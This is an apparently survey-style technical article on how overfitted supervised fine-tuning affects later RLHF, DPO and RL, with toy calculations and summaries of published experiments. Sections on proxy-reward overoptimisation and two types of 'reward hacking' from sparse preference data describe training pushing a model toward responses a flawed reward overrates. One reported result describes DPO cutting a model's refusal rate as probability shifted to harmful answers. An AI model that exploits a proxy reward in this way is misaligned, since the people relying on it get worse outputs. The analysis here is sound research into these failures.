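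They also used a test that separates the two conditions fairly well. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised the policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model's scores were lower. SFT doesn't optimise against a reward model, so there is no reason to expect such a gap from SFT alone. The test can miss overoptimisation if both reward models make the same mistakes.

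### The local trade-off between reward and KL divergence

The exact solution shows how the spread of rewards under the reference policy affects the trade-off. Let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, for one prompt. When $\beta$ is large, the exponential in the exact solution is close to a straight line, and the optimal policy is approximately

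$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(1 + \frac{r(x,y) - \mu}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its reward is from average. Multiplying by the reward and summing gives the gain in average reward. For small changes, KL divergence is half the average squared relative change in probability. So

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \text{gain} \approx s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

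This approximation is derived, and it becomes exact as the KL divergence approaches zero. If $s$ halves, the same small divergence yields half as much reward, and a given small gain requires four times as much divergence.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* gives a rougher version of the argument. A small change to the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size but the KL divergence in proportion to its square, unless the initial policy is already at a maximum or minimum of reward. The authors saw no reason to expect this exception, because nobody had optimised the initial policy for reward. In their runs, reward was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with roughly parallel lines for models of different sizes. They guessed that the line might be an upper bound, and Mroueh later proved a bound of that form.

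If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that are correct. The value of $s$ is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.14 when 2% or 98% are.

When training covers many prompts with one $\beta$, the same derivation gives the same formula, with $s$ replaced by its root mean square over prompts. Most of the optimum's divergence is then on the prompts where rewards still vary. The stricter version of the problem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) prevents this by limiting the divergence separately for each prompt. A policy that has overfitted only some prompts would lose more under that version.

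### A broad and a concentrated reference

Now let A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the exact solution at $\beta = 1$ for three reference policies. The first two are the earlier and later policies from the start of this section. The third concentrates on C, the best response, instead of A, the worst.

| Reference (A, B, C) | s | Reward before | Reward after | Gain | KL (nats) |
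|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 1.064 | 0.564 | 0.297 |
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.185 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| 0.005, 0.015, 0.98 | 0.185 | 1.975 | 1.993 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The concentrated reference in the second row gains much less, but its gain per nat, 1.6, is not far below the broad reference's 1.9 because both use the same $\beta$. Along the exact solution, the slope of the reward-KL curve equals $\beta$, so at $\beta = 1$ both policies stop where one more nat would bring one more unit of reward. The policy that starts from the concentrated reference reaches that point after very little KL.

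A fair comparison holds either the divergence or the reward fixed. At a divergence of 0.30 nats, the reward has risen by 0.56 from the broad reference and by 0.26 from the concentrated one. Reaching the broad reference's final reward of 1.06 from the concentrated reference takes about 2.04 nats and a $\beta$ of about 0.37. The first 0.69 nats raise the reward to 0.5, where the broad reference started. The remaining 1.35 nats add 0.56, the same gain that took 0.30 nats from the broad reference.

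The square-root formula underestimates the gains in both cases, giving 0.52 instead of 0.56 and 0.06 instead of 0.08. At 0.30 nats it predicts 0.14 for the concentrated reference, about half the true figure. B and C are rare under that reference but much better than A, and a standard deviation doesn't capture how useful they become once the policy has moved some way towards them.

For the same reason, $s$ is not quite the same as the $\sigma$ in Mroueh's limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. That limit holds at every divergence, so $\sigma$ must allow for rare, very good responses and can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the example, the smallest valid $\sigma$ is about 0.75 for the broad reference and 0.61 for the concentrated one. Overfitting has therefore cut the initial slope by 72% but the limit by only 19%. The optimal policy reaches the limit just over 5 nats from the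 concentrated reference, where it gives C 98% of the time.

A real training run may never reach that point. C appears once in 200 samples from the concentrated policy, and an algorithm that learns from samples can reward only the responses that appear in them. With more than three responses, overfitting could make the best ones so rare that no realistic number of samples would include them.

### When overfitting favours good responses

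The third reference policy in the table has the same standard deviation as the second, 0.185, but its reward is already 1.975 out of a possible 2. Gaining the remaining 0.025 takes only 0.02 nats of KL. At $\beta = 1$ its gain per nat is 2.6, the highest of the three. Its curve is flat because it starts near the maximum reward, not because it uses KL inefficiently.

This case is quite plausible, because developers choose demonstrations for their quality. A policy that has memorised good answers may do very well on prompts like those in its training data, even though its held-out loss shows that it assigns those answers too much probability on other prompts.

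A small $s$ alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether overfitting has done harm. It means that nearly all of the policy's responses get nearly the same reward, but they may be the best responses or the worst. Judging the harm also requires the average reward and an estimate of how much better the best available responses are. Reporting only the gain from preference optimisation would make the third policy look like the worst start, even though it ends with the highest reward.

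### When the overfitted policy is also the reference

When an overfitted SFT model is also the reference, the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the model's overfitted behaviour. Going from the concentrated policy back to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 uses 0.90 nats of KL divergence before the policy improves at all on what people would write.

That figure equals the rise in held-out loss, from 0.90 to 1.80, because held-out loss is the entropy of people's answers plus the KL divergence of those answers from the model. The entropy doesn't change during training, so any rise in the loss is a rise in the divergence needed to return to the way people answer. The validation loss in *SignalReasoner* rose by about 0.026. If that is an average per token, as is usual, it comes to 13 nats over a 500-token response. But preference optimisation doesn't have to restore every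 lost response, so the extra divergence it requires could be far smaller.

A concentrated reference directly limits best-of-n sampling, which can only choose among the responses the reference produces. With $n = 16$, the broad reference produces C at least once 81% of the time, and the average reward of the chosen response is 1.81. The concentrated reference does so only 8% of the time, and the average reward is 0.35. The usual best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of 1.84 nats for both, but the true values are 1.62 for the broad reference and 0.51 for the concentrated one. Best-of-n barely changes the concentrated reference's output distribution, but a plot based on the formula would show a large divergence with little gain in reward.

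Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two samples coincide. At $n = 16$, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if that probability is under about 0.0002. They propose a better estimate that uses the chosen response's probability under the reference. If the response is so likely that it almost always appears among the $n$ samples, the estimate is close to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the response is very unlikely, the estimate is close to the usual formula. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence, and the results of tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

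Best-of-n mostly stops working when overfitting produces exact repeats, but it becomes KL-inefficient when overfitting produces paraphrases. Sixteen paraphrases of one answer are different responses, and a reward model will usually give them slightly different scores, so the formula is close to correct and the divergence is real. But that divergence comes from choosing between wordings, and the gain is limited to the small spread of their rewards.

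A concentrated reference also covers good responses poorly. To measure coverage, Aminian and colleagues divide the square of each response's probability under the optimal policy by its probability under the reference, then sum the results. A lower sum means better coverage. If the optimal policy always gives C, the sum is one divided by the reference's probability of C, which is 10 for the broad reference, 200 for the concentrated one and 1.02 for the one that favours C.

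If the same policy generates the response pairs for labelling, the preference data have the same problem. Out of 1,000 pairs from the broad policy, about 540 compare two different responses and 180 compare C with something else. For the concentrated policy, the figures are 39 and 10. Preference optimisation would then have to estimate the quality of C, the best response, from ten noisy labels.

Near-duplicate pairs don't make up for this. Feng and colleagues show that a pair is most informative when the two responses are about equally good, which makes the label hard to predict, but affect the model's parameters very differently. Two paraphrases are equally good, but they affect the parameters in similar ways.

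### When the overfitted policy is only the start

Training can instead start from the overfitted policy while measuring KL divergence from an earlier, broader reference model, as in Feng and colleagues' overfitted-start experiment. In the example, the run then begins 0.42 nats from the reference, with an average reward of only 0.025. A policy trained well for reward would have reached an average of 1.18 at the same divergence.

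The exact solution is still the same as for the broad reference, with a reward of 1.06 at a KL of 0.30 nats. The reward-KL curve of a fully successful run therefore moves left as well as up, as the policy returns to responses that SFT suppressed.

A less successful run might only reweight what the overfitted start already produces, without using the reference to recover the rest. Reaching a reward of 1.06 this way requires probabilities of about 0.42, 0.10 and 0.48. This policy is 0.50 nats from the broad reference, compared with 0.30 for the optimum, so the overfitted start has added 0.20 nats. It is also 2.04 nats from the concentrated start. KL figures from the two configurations therefore can't be plotted on one axis, even when the trained policies are identical.

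The best-of-n formula measures divergence from the policy that generates the samples, so it can't be used here to measure divergence from the broad reference. Best-of-16 from the overfitted starting policy ends only 0.03 nats from the broad reference, closer than the starting policy was, but the formula gives 1.84 nats.

Whether training reaches the exact solution depends on how quickly the policy can change. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance under the initial policy. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time at least ten times as long, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. The result covers training time but not how much KL divergence the gain requires. It also implies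 that a reward model can work well for one policy but improve another very slowly, so overfitting a policy could make training slow with a reward model that would otherwise have worked well.

Their proof assumes that the starting policy is also the reference. When the two differ, the KL penalty pushes the policy back towards the lost responses from the first step. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score per response, exact gradient ascent raises a response's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average, after subtracting the KL penalty. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, the initial rate for C is 0.15 from the broad start. It is 0.010 when the concentrated policy is both start and reference, and 0.027 when the concentrated policy is the start and the broad policy is the reference. The broad reference therefore makes initial learning almost three times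 as fast, but the rate is still less than a fifth of that from the broad start.

Sampling makes the problem worse in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all the responses earn the same reward, the group provides no learning signal. Aphale and Liu show that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, this happens to most groups once the success rate falls below 8.3%. At a success rate of 2%, 85% of groups contain no correct answer.

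These calculations show that an overfitted start slows learning in simple settings. The claim that a large language model would get stuck near such a start, rather than just learn more slowly, is a conjecture. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so progress on one prompt might restore lost responses on another, or suppress them further.

The source of the preference data matters more in this configuration. The optimum for the broad reference gives C 34% of the time, but if the overfitted start generates the pairs, only about 1% of them include C. Pairs from the reference would cover C much better, but they could miss new responses that overfitting has introduced, and the labels would then not cover what the policy currently produces.

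### When the reward is a proxy

So far the policy has optimised the true reward. With a proxy, the small-divergence derivation needs one change. The policy now moves towards responses with high proxy rewards, and the true reward improves only as far as the two agree:

$$\text{true gain} \approx \rho\, s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's responses. If $\rho$ is negative, the true reward falls from the first step.

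A concentrated reference can lower $\rho$ as well as $s$. Suppose each of A, B and C stands for many wordings, and the proxy adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each wording. The correlation is then 0.91 under the broad reference and 0.53 under the concentrated one. The initial slope is about six times smaller under the concentrated reference than under the broad one, compared with 3.6 times smaller when optimising the true reward. This assumes that errors stay this large among near-identical responses, which is a conjecture. A reward model may make the same mistake on all of them, which wouldn't change which one it prefers.

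The proxy's errors on rare responses matter more as the divergence from the reference grows. We can see this by adding a fourth response, D, which both references give once in a thousand times. Its true reward is 0, but the proxy scores it at 4. With the broad reference and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives D only 2.5% of the time, and the true reward is 1.04. Before we added D, the concentrated reference needed $\beta = 0.37$ to reach a similar reward. At that value, the optimal policy now gives D about 96% of the time, and the true reward drops to about 0.05.

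This happens because the exponential in the exact solution multiplies D's probability, relative to A's, by about 55 for the broad reference and about 50,000 for the concentrated one. Overfitting might make bad responses rarer too, but even if it made D twenty times rarer, as it did C, the policy would still give D about half the time. A concentrated reference is KL-inefficient, and a developer who lowers $\beta$ to compensate can cause overoptimisation.

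Preference data from the overfitted policy make such errors more likely. A thousand pairs would include D only about twice. Zhu and colleagues showed that a single unlucky label can then make a response's fitted reward grow towards infinity. Mroueh's analysis also covers overestimation by the proxy. If the overestimate grows enough as the policy moves away from the reference, the true gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ minus a penalty that grows with divergence. This would explain why measured true rewards can fall.

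If the overfitted policy is only the starting point, the exact solution keeps $\beta = 1$ and D stays at 2.5%. This protection only works if training returns to the broad reference's responses. A run that only reweights the overfitted policy's own responses needs the same extreme reweighting as before and favours D just as strongly.

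## How direct preference optimisation behaves from an overconfident start

The exact solution describes where DPO would end up with unlimited training and plentiful, accurate preference data. In a real run, the result also depends on how heavily the loss weights each pair during training. That weight depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference on the two responses, not on how probable they are. When the starting policy is also the reference, the weight starts at one half whether the policy gives the rejected response a probability of one in two or one in a billion. Overfitting makes extreme probabilities more common.

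### The squeezing effect

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ lowers the log probability of one token, $y$, and $p$ denotes the probabilities before the step. The logit of $y$ falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)$. The logit of every other token $i$ rises by $\eta p_i$, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest rise. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect.

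In the toy case, A, B and C are single tokens with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and people preferred C to B. The first two rows show what happens when a step with $\eta = 1$ only pushes down B. The last row shows what happens when the step pushes down A instead.

| Start (A, B, C) | Token pushed down | A after | B after | C after | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | B | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
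| Peaked: 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | B | 0.969 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| Peaked: 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | A | 0.886 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.15 → 0.17 |

From the flat start, A and C each gain half of the probability that B loses. From the peaked start, A's logit rises by 0.9 and C's by 0.05, so A gains probability from both B and C, and C loses 54% of its probability. The log ratio of C to B grows by exactly 1 in both cases, so the DPO loss falls by the same amount. With the more overfitted policy from the previous section (0.98, 0.015 and 0.005), C loses 62% of its probability.

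The last row shows that a peaked policy does no harm if the rejected response is the likely one. A policy usually assigns high probability to its own samples, which is one argument for on-policy sampling.

Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The effect tends to grow as the distribution becomes more peaked and as the rejected token becomes less likely. In a demonstration with 50 classes, they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001. One class gained a lot of probability, and even classes that had been fairly likely lost heavily.

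The table shows only the downward push on B, but the DPO update also pushes C up. If both pushes act on the same distribution, the terms in $p$ cancel. C's logit rises by 1, B's falls by 1 and A's doesn't change, so C goes from 0.05 to 0.13 even from the peaked start. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. But once two responses have diverged, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so the downward push on a rejected token is no longer matched by an equal upward push in the same context. Because the model shares its parameters across contexts, the effect of that downward push can spread to the preferred response.

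SFT on the preferred responses probably makes the imbalance worse. The push on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the downward push on a rejected token with a probability of 0.01 is about ten times the upward push on a preferred token with a probability of 0.9 (0.99 against 0.1). This follows from the formula for a single softmax and is only a rough guide to a whole network.

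DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy separates its two responses, but the weight may shrink too late. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already distinguishes easily. The loss on such a pair is small, but the weight often stays large enough that DPO keeps pushing down the rejected response.

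### Longer supervised training before DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, training them on 5,000 examples at a time. They tracked the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. All of these eventually fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log probabilities of the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. In one set of runs, this total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the preferred responses.

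They also ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, with the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the SFT, the faster the log probabilities fell during DPO. They attribute this to longer SFT making the distribution more peaked, which leaves the rejected responses already very unlikely when DPO begins.

This experiment varied the length of SFT, so it is the most direct evidence that an overconfident start makes squeezing worse. It doesn't show that the ten-epoch model had overfitted in the sense of a rising held-out loss. It also doesn't show that the model's answers ended up worse, because it compares log probabilities of fixed responses. Experiments that start DPO from different SFT checkpoints and score the final answers test whether longer SFT leads to worse answers after DPO.

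A second experiment measured answer quality more directly. Ren and Sutherland added the rejected responses to the SFT data to make them less improbable when DPO began. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model this way for two epochs and compared it with a model that had ordinary SFT. Before DPO, the model with the extended data was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After two, four and six epochs of DPO, it won 65%, 69% and 67% when ChatGPT judged, and 52%, 60% and 54% when Claude did. Squeezing was also weaker. However, this model had seen twice as many SFT examples, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data.

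The remedy had a much smaller effect in a later test. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 5,000 pairs and measured the average change in log probability.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
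| Gated DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

A fall of 11.9 in log-probability makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. Extended SFT partly protected the unrelated responses but not the preferred ones. The gated method instead multiplies the rejected response's term in the loss by $\sigma(50(s - 0.1))$, where $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The multiplier is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, one half at $s = 0.1$ and about 0.01 near zero, so training mostly stops lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already improbable. The method's success suggests that the damage comes from lowering those probabilities further, and that a better starting policy alone won't always prevent it. Mouiche and Bahi changed the content of the SFT data but did not test how overfitting affects the result.

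Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the problem in a classifier with three classes. They trained it on the first class for ten epochs to mimic SFT, then trained it to lower the probability of the second. The first class gained probability and the other two lost it. They attribute this to the downward push enlarging the model's errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Their remedy computes the gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights. In tests on GPT-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the probability of the preferred responses and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. The classifier experiment imitates an overconfident start, but it doesn't compare different degrees of overconfidence.

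### Likelihood displacement and its other causes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while the training loss is also falling. Squeezing is one way this can happen. Displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good or better, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

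Displacement can occur even in the exact solution. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people prefer B to A and C to both. At β = 0.5, the exact solution can lower B's probability from 0.30 to 0.16 because it shifts probability towards C.

Razin and colleagues also show that displacement doesn't require an overfitted start. They gave three models one epoch of SFT, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They found similar results in base models without SFT.

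They attribute this to the two answers being too similar. A model represents the context as a vector, and a token's logit depends on how well the token's own vector lines up with the context vector. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and tokens differ only in how much they express agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is then +1, which points towards "Yes". One unit step changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. If "Never", "No" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, two such steps change them to 0.004, 0.24 and 0.76. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has increased, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

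The same thing can happen with longer answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the preference pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

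An SFT term keeps the probability of the preferred response close to its starting value. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses one, and the reward of the preferred responses stayed within about 0.07 of zero while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. But the term doesn't determine which other responses gain probability.

A lower probability for the preferred response isn't always harmful. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related losses. A higher likelihood of the preferred responses did not reliably raise the win rate, and a slightly lower likelihood tended to make outputs more varied and improve results on new prompts.

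Shi and colleagues suggest watching the entropy of the ten most likely tokens as the preferred response loses probability. If entropy rises, the response's tokens are still the most likely, but alternatives are becoming more probable. If entropy starts to fall, other tokens are becoming dominant. An overfitted policy might benefit from the rise in entropy, because it starts out giving its memorised responses too much probability. This is an inference, since Shi and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models.

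### Premature satisfaction

Squeezing comes from pushing down too hard on a rejected response that is already unlikely. When the rejected response is too likely, DPO can instead stop pushing it down too early. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*.

Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the policy's margin, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same quantity for the reference. A negative margin means that the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In this notation, DPO's weight on a pair is

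$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

In their example, $\beta = 1$, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -3$ and $\Delta_\theta = -1$. The reference makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and the policy has reduced this to 2.7 times. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but its margin is 2 higher than the reference's, so the weight has dropped from 0.5 to $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$. With a more typical $\beta$ of 0.1, margins of −30 and −10 would give the same weight, which is plausible for long responses.

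Yuan and colleagues call a pair pessimistic when $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is negative. They measured how often this happens on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with three Llama-3-8B reference models: a base model, an SFT model and a model already trained on preferences with SimPO, a method that needs no reference model. Fewer pairs were pessimistic with stronger references, but about 45% still were with the SimPO model.

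Whether this is "premature" depends partly on the goal of training. If people choose the preferred response 88% of the time, its reward is higher by 2, and the exact solution for $\beta = 1$ has a margin of $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + 2$. In the example that margin is −1, so even the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective leaves the pair in the wrong order. Averaged over many labels, DPO's upward and downward pushes on the margin would balance at this point.

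Overfitting can decide whether a pair ends up in the right order. In the previous section's broad reference, A and C have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, so the margin of C over A is −1.79. Adding 2 brings it to +0.21, and C becomes more likely than A. In the concentrated reference the margin is −5.28. Adding 2 brings it only to −3.28, so A is still 27 times as likely as C, even though the preference data, $\beta$ and the final weight are the same.

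The effect depends on what the policy has overfitted to. SFT on the preferred responses in the preference data should raise $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and make pessimistic pairs rarer, while overfitting to other data could make such pairs more extreme. Yuan and colleagues compared different kinds of reference but did not vary the length of SFT, so overfitting's role in premature satisfaction is inferred.

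Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the loss with $\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Pairs that the reference already ranks correctly get ordinary DPO. On a pessimistic pair, HyPO treats the reference as neutral, so in the example the weight becomes $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, about six times the DPO weight. The weight then falls below one half only when the policy ranks the pair correctly.

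When HyPO and DPO started from the same SFT checkpoint with identical settings, HyPO increased the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. The full recipe did better, with an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across two benchmarks and four starting models, but it also used a stronger reference and required a wider margin on every pair. In Llama-3 ablations, removing both additions lowered results by 4.2 percentage points on average, while standard DPO was 8.9 points behind the full recipe, so the clipping accounts for roughly half of the gain.

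When a label is wrong and the reference correctly favours the other response, clipping makes HyPO push the policy towards the mistake harder than DPO would, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Clipping also removes the reference's restraint on the pairs where the policy has furthest to go, which probably increases KL divergence. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether HyPO achieves higher reward at the same divergence.

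### Two kinds of reward hacking in offline data

Squeezing and premature satisfaction can both occur when every label is right. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse errors that arise by chance when offline data contain too few comparisons of some responses. In their Type I reward hacking, a poor response that the data barely cover looks good, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, good responses that the data cover poorly look bad, so training makes a good initial model worse. They prove that both types can occur by constructing examples with three-armed bandits, which amount to one prompt with three possible responses.

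The toy case can illustrate both types. The starting policy has overfitted good demonstrations and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.005, 0.015 and 0.98, for an average reward of 1.975. Type I can arise from a single unlucky label, as in Zhu and colleagues' example. If the data contain a thousand comparisons of B with C but only one of A with C, A has a 12% chance of winning its one comparison. If A wins, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy puts all its probability on A, for any value of $\beta$. The average reward then falls to 0, at a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the starting policy.

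For Type II, suppose the data compare A with B a thousand times, but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of losing that comparison. If it does, the training loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero. With $\beta = 1$, the policy then ends at about 0.11 for A and 0.89 for B. Its average reward drops to 0.89, and it moves 4 nats from where it started.

These results describe the limit of unlimited training. A run that stops early would end somewhere between the starting policy and that limit, and a confident start could then help or hurt. If overfitting has made a bad response very rare, training takes longer to promote it by mistake, but a good response that has become rare also takes longer to recover.

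Rashidinejad and Tian did not vary how overfitted the initial model was, so any role for overfitting in either type is an inference. Type II is the more obvious danger for a policy that has memorised excellent demonstrations when its preference data come from other models and rarely contain such answers. Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER-DL, combines a more robust reward objective with preference labels that change during training. Other methods use importance weighting or chi-squared losses.

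### Too little supervised training

DPO can also work poorly after too little SFT. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, cite earlier evidence that models without effective SFT do badly after DPO, and offer an explanation based on the gradient. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, each divided by the reference's. The loss's gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times as large as its gradient with respect to $x_2$. If $x_1$ has risen to 1.5 and $x_2$ has fallen to 0.5, the gradient on the rejected response is three times as large. DPO would then mostly teach the model what to avoid, which does little to help a model that rarely produces good answers.

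They ran no experiments, and the argument depends on the choice of variables, because the two gradients are always equal in size when taken with respect to log probabilities. The analysis also treats the two probabilities as if training could change them independently, which leaves out the softmax coupling that causes the squeezing effect.

The practical point is more convincing than this derivation. A base model may not follow instructions reliably, and preference pairs are an indirect way to teach it to do so. Yuan and colleagues also found that stronger references are pessimistic less often, which suggests that some SFT helps DPO rank pairs correctly. Squeezing was mildest without any SFT in Ren and Sutherland's comparison, but this doesn't make a base model the best starting point.

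## Whether longer supervised training harms the next stage

Several recent studies report that a language model can have too much SFT before RL. Each further pass over the demonstrations may raise the model's score before RL, but RL then improves it less. Some of these studies find only this smaller gain, while others find that the final score also falls, so the developer has used extra compute to get a weaker model.

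Most of the evidence consists of accuracy scores on maths and similar tasks in which a program checks the final answer, rather than curves of reward against KL divergence. It is relevant to how much reward later training can gain, but has little relevance to overoptimisation of a learned reward, because the proxy and true rewards cannot differ much when a program checks the answer.

### Repeating the same demonstrations

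Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, used models they had pretrained themselves, so they knew what data each one had seen. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs on 100,000 maths questions with answers. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule, so the 2-epoch model, for example, was not a snapshot of a longer run. They then trained each model using RL with PPO on another 100,000 questions, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct.

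Maths accuracy levelled off at about 8 epochs of SFT. On other tasks, such as reasoning about code and tables, accuracy peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined. RL gains were smaller in the models with the longest SFT. Qi and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, which they think leaves RL little room to improve the model.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. When they trained Mistral-NeMo-12B repeatedly on the same examples, the score after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs, but the score after RL stopped improving after two. The model trained for eight epochs was better before RL than the one trained for two, but visibly worse after RL. SFT substantially raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, but the score after RL got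 worse. They repeated RL at least four times for each recipe and reported the best result, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain these findings.

In one set of Llama-3-8B models, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL (a correlation of about 0.66). Models that scored higher after SFT usually scored higher after RL too, but with many exceptions. For the same amount of SFT compute, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

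In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more extreme contrast. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter EvoLM model on maths for either 2 or 32 epochs, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so that the two models differed only in training time. Both models then went through the same RL with GRPO.

| Measure | 2 epochs of SFT | 32 epochs of SFT |
|---|---|---|
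| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| MATH-500, several attempts | 30.5% | 27.0% |
| Average score before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |

The 32-epoch model started 0.9 points ahead of the other model, but it gained 4.9 points from RL while the other gained 7.9, so it finished 2.1 points behind. Before RL, it was slightly better with one attempt at each problem but already worse with several.

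The averages combine five maths benchmarks with three general ones, including ARC-Challenge, whose multiple-choice questions mostly have four options. Both models scored below chance on ARC-Challenge, with under 14% before RL and under 23% afterwards. They probably often failed to give a readable answer, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected format. However, the maths average shows the same pattern, with 20.0 after RL for the 2-epoch model and 17.5 for the other.

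During RL, the 32-epoch model had larger gradients, but its weights changed less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that RL can no longer reshape the model effectively. Large gradients could produce small weight changes if they point in different directions from step to step and largely cancel out. Common optimisers also rescale their updates, so a larger gradient doesn't always produce a larger step. This explanation is a conjecture, and the measurements would also fit others.

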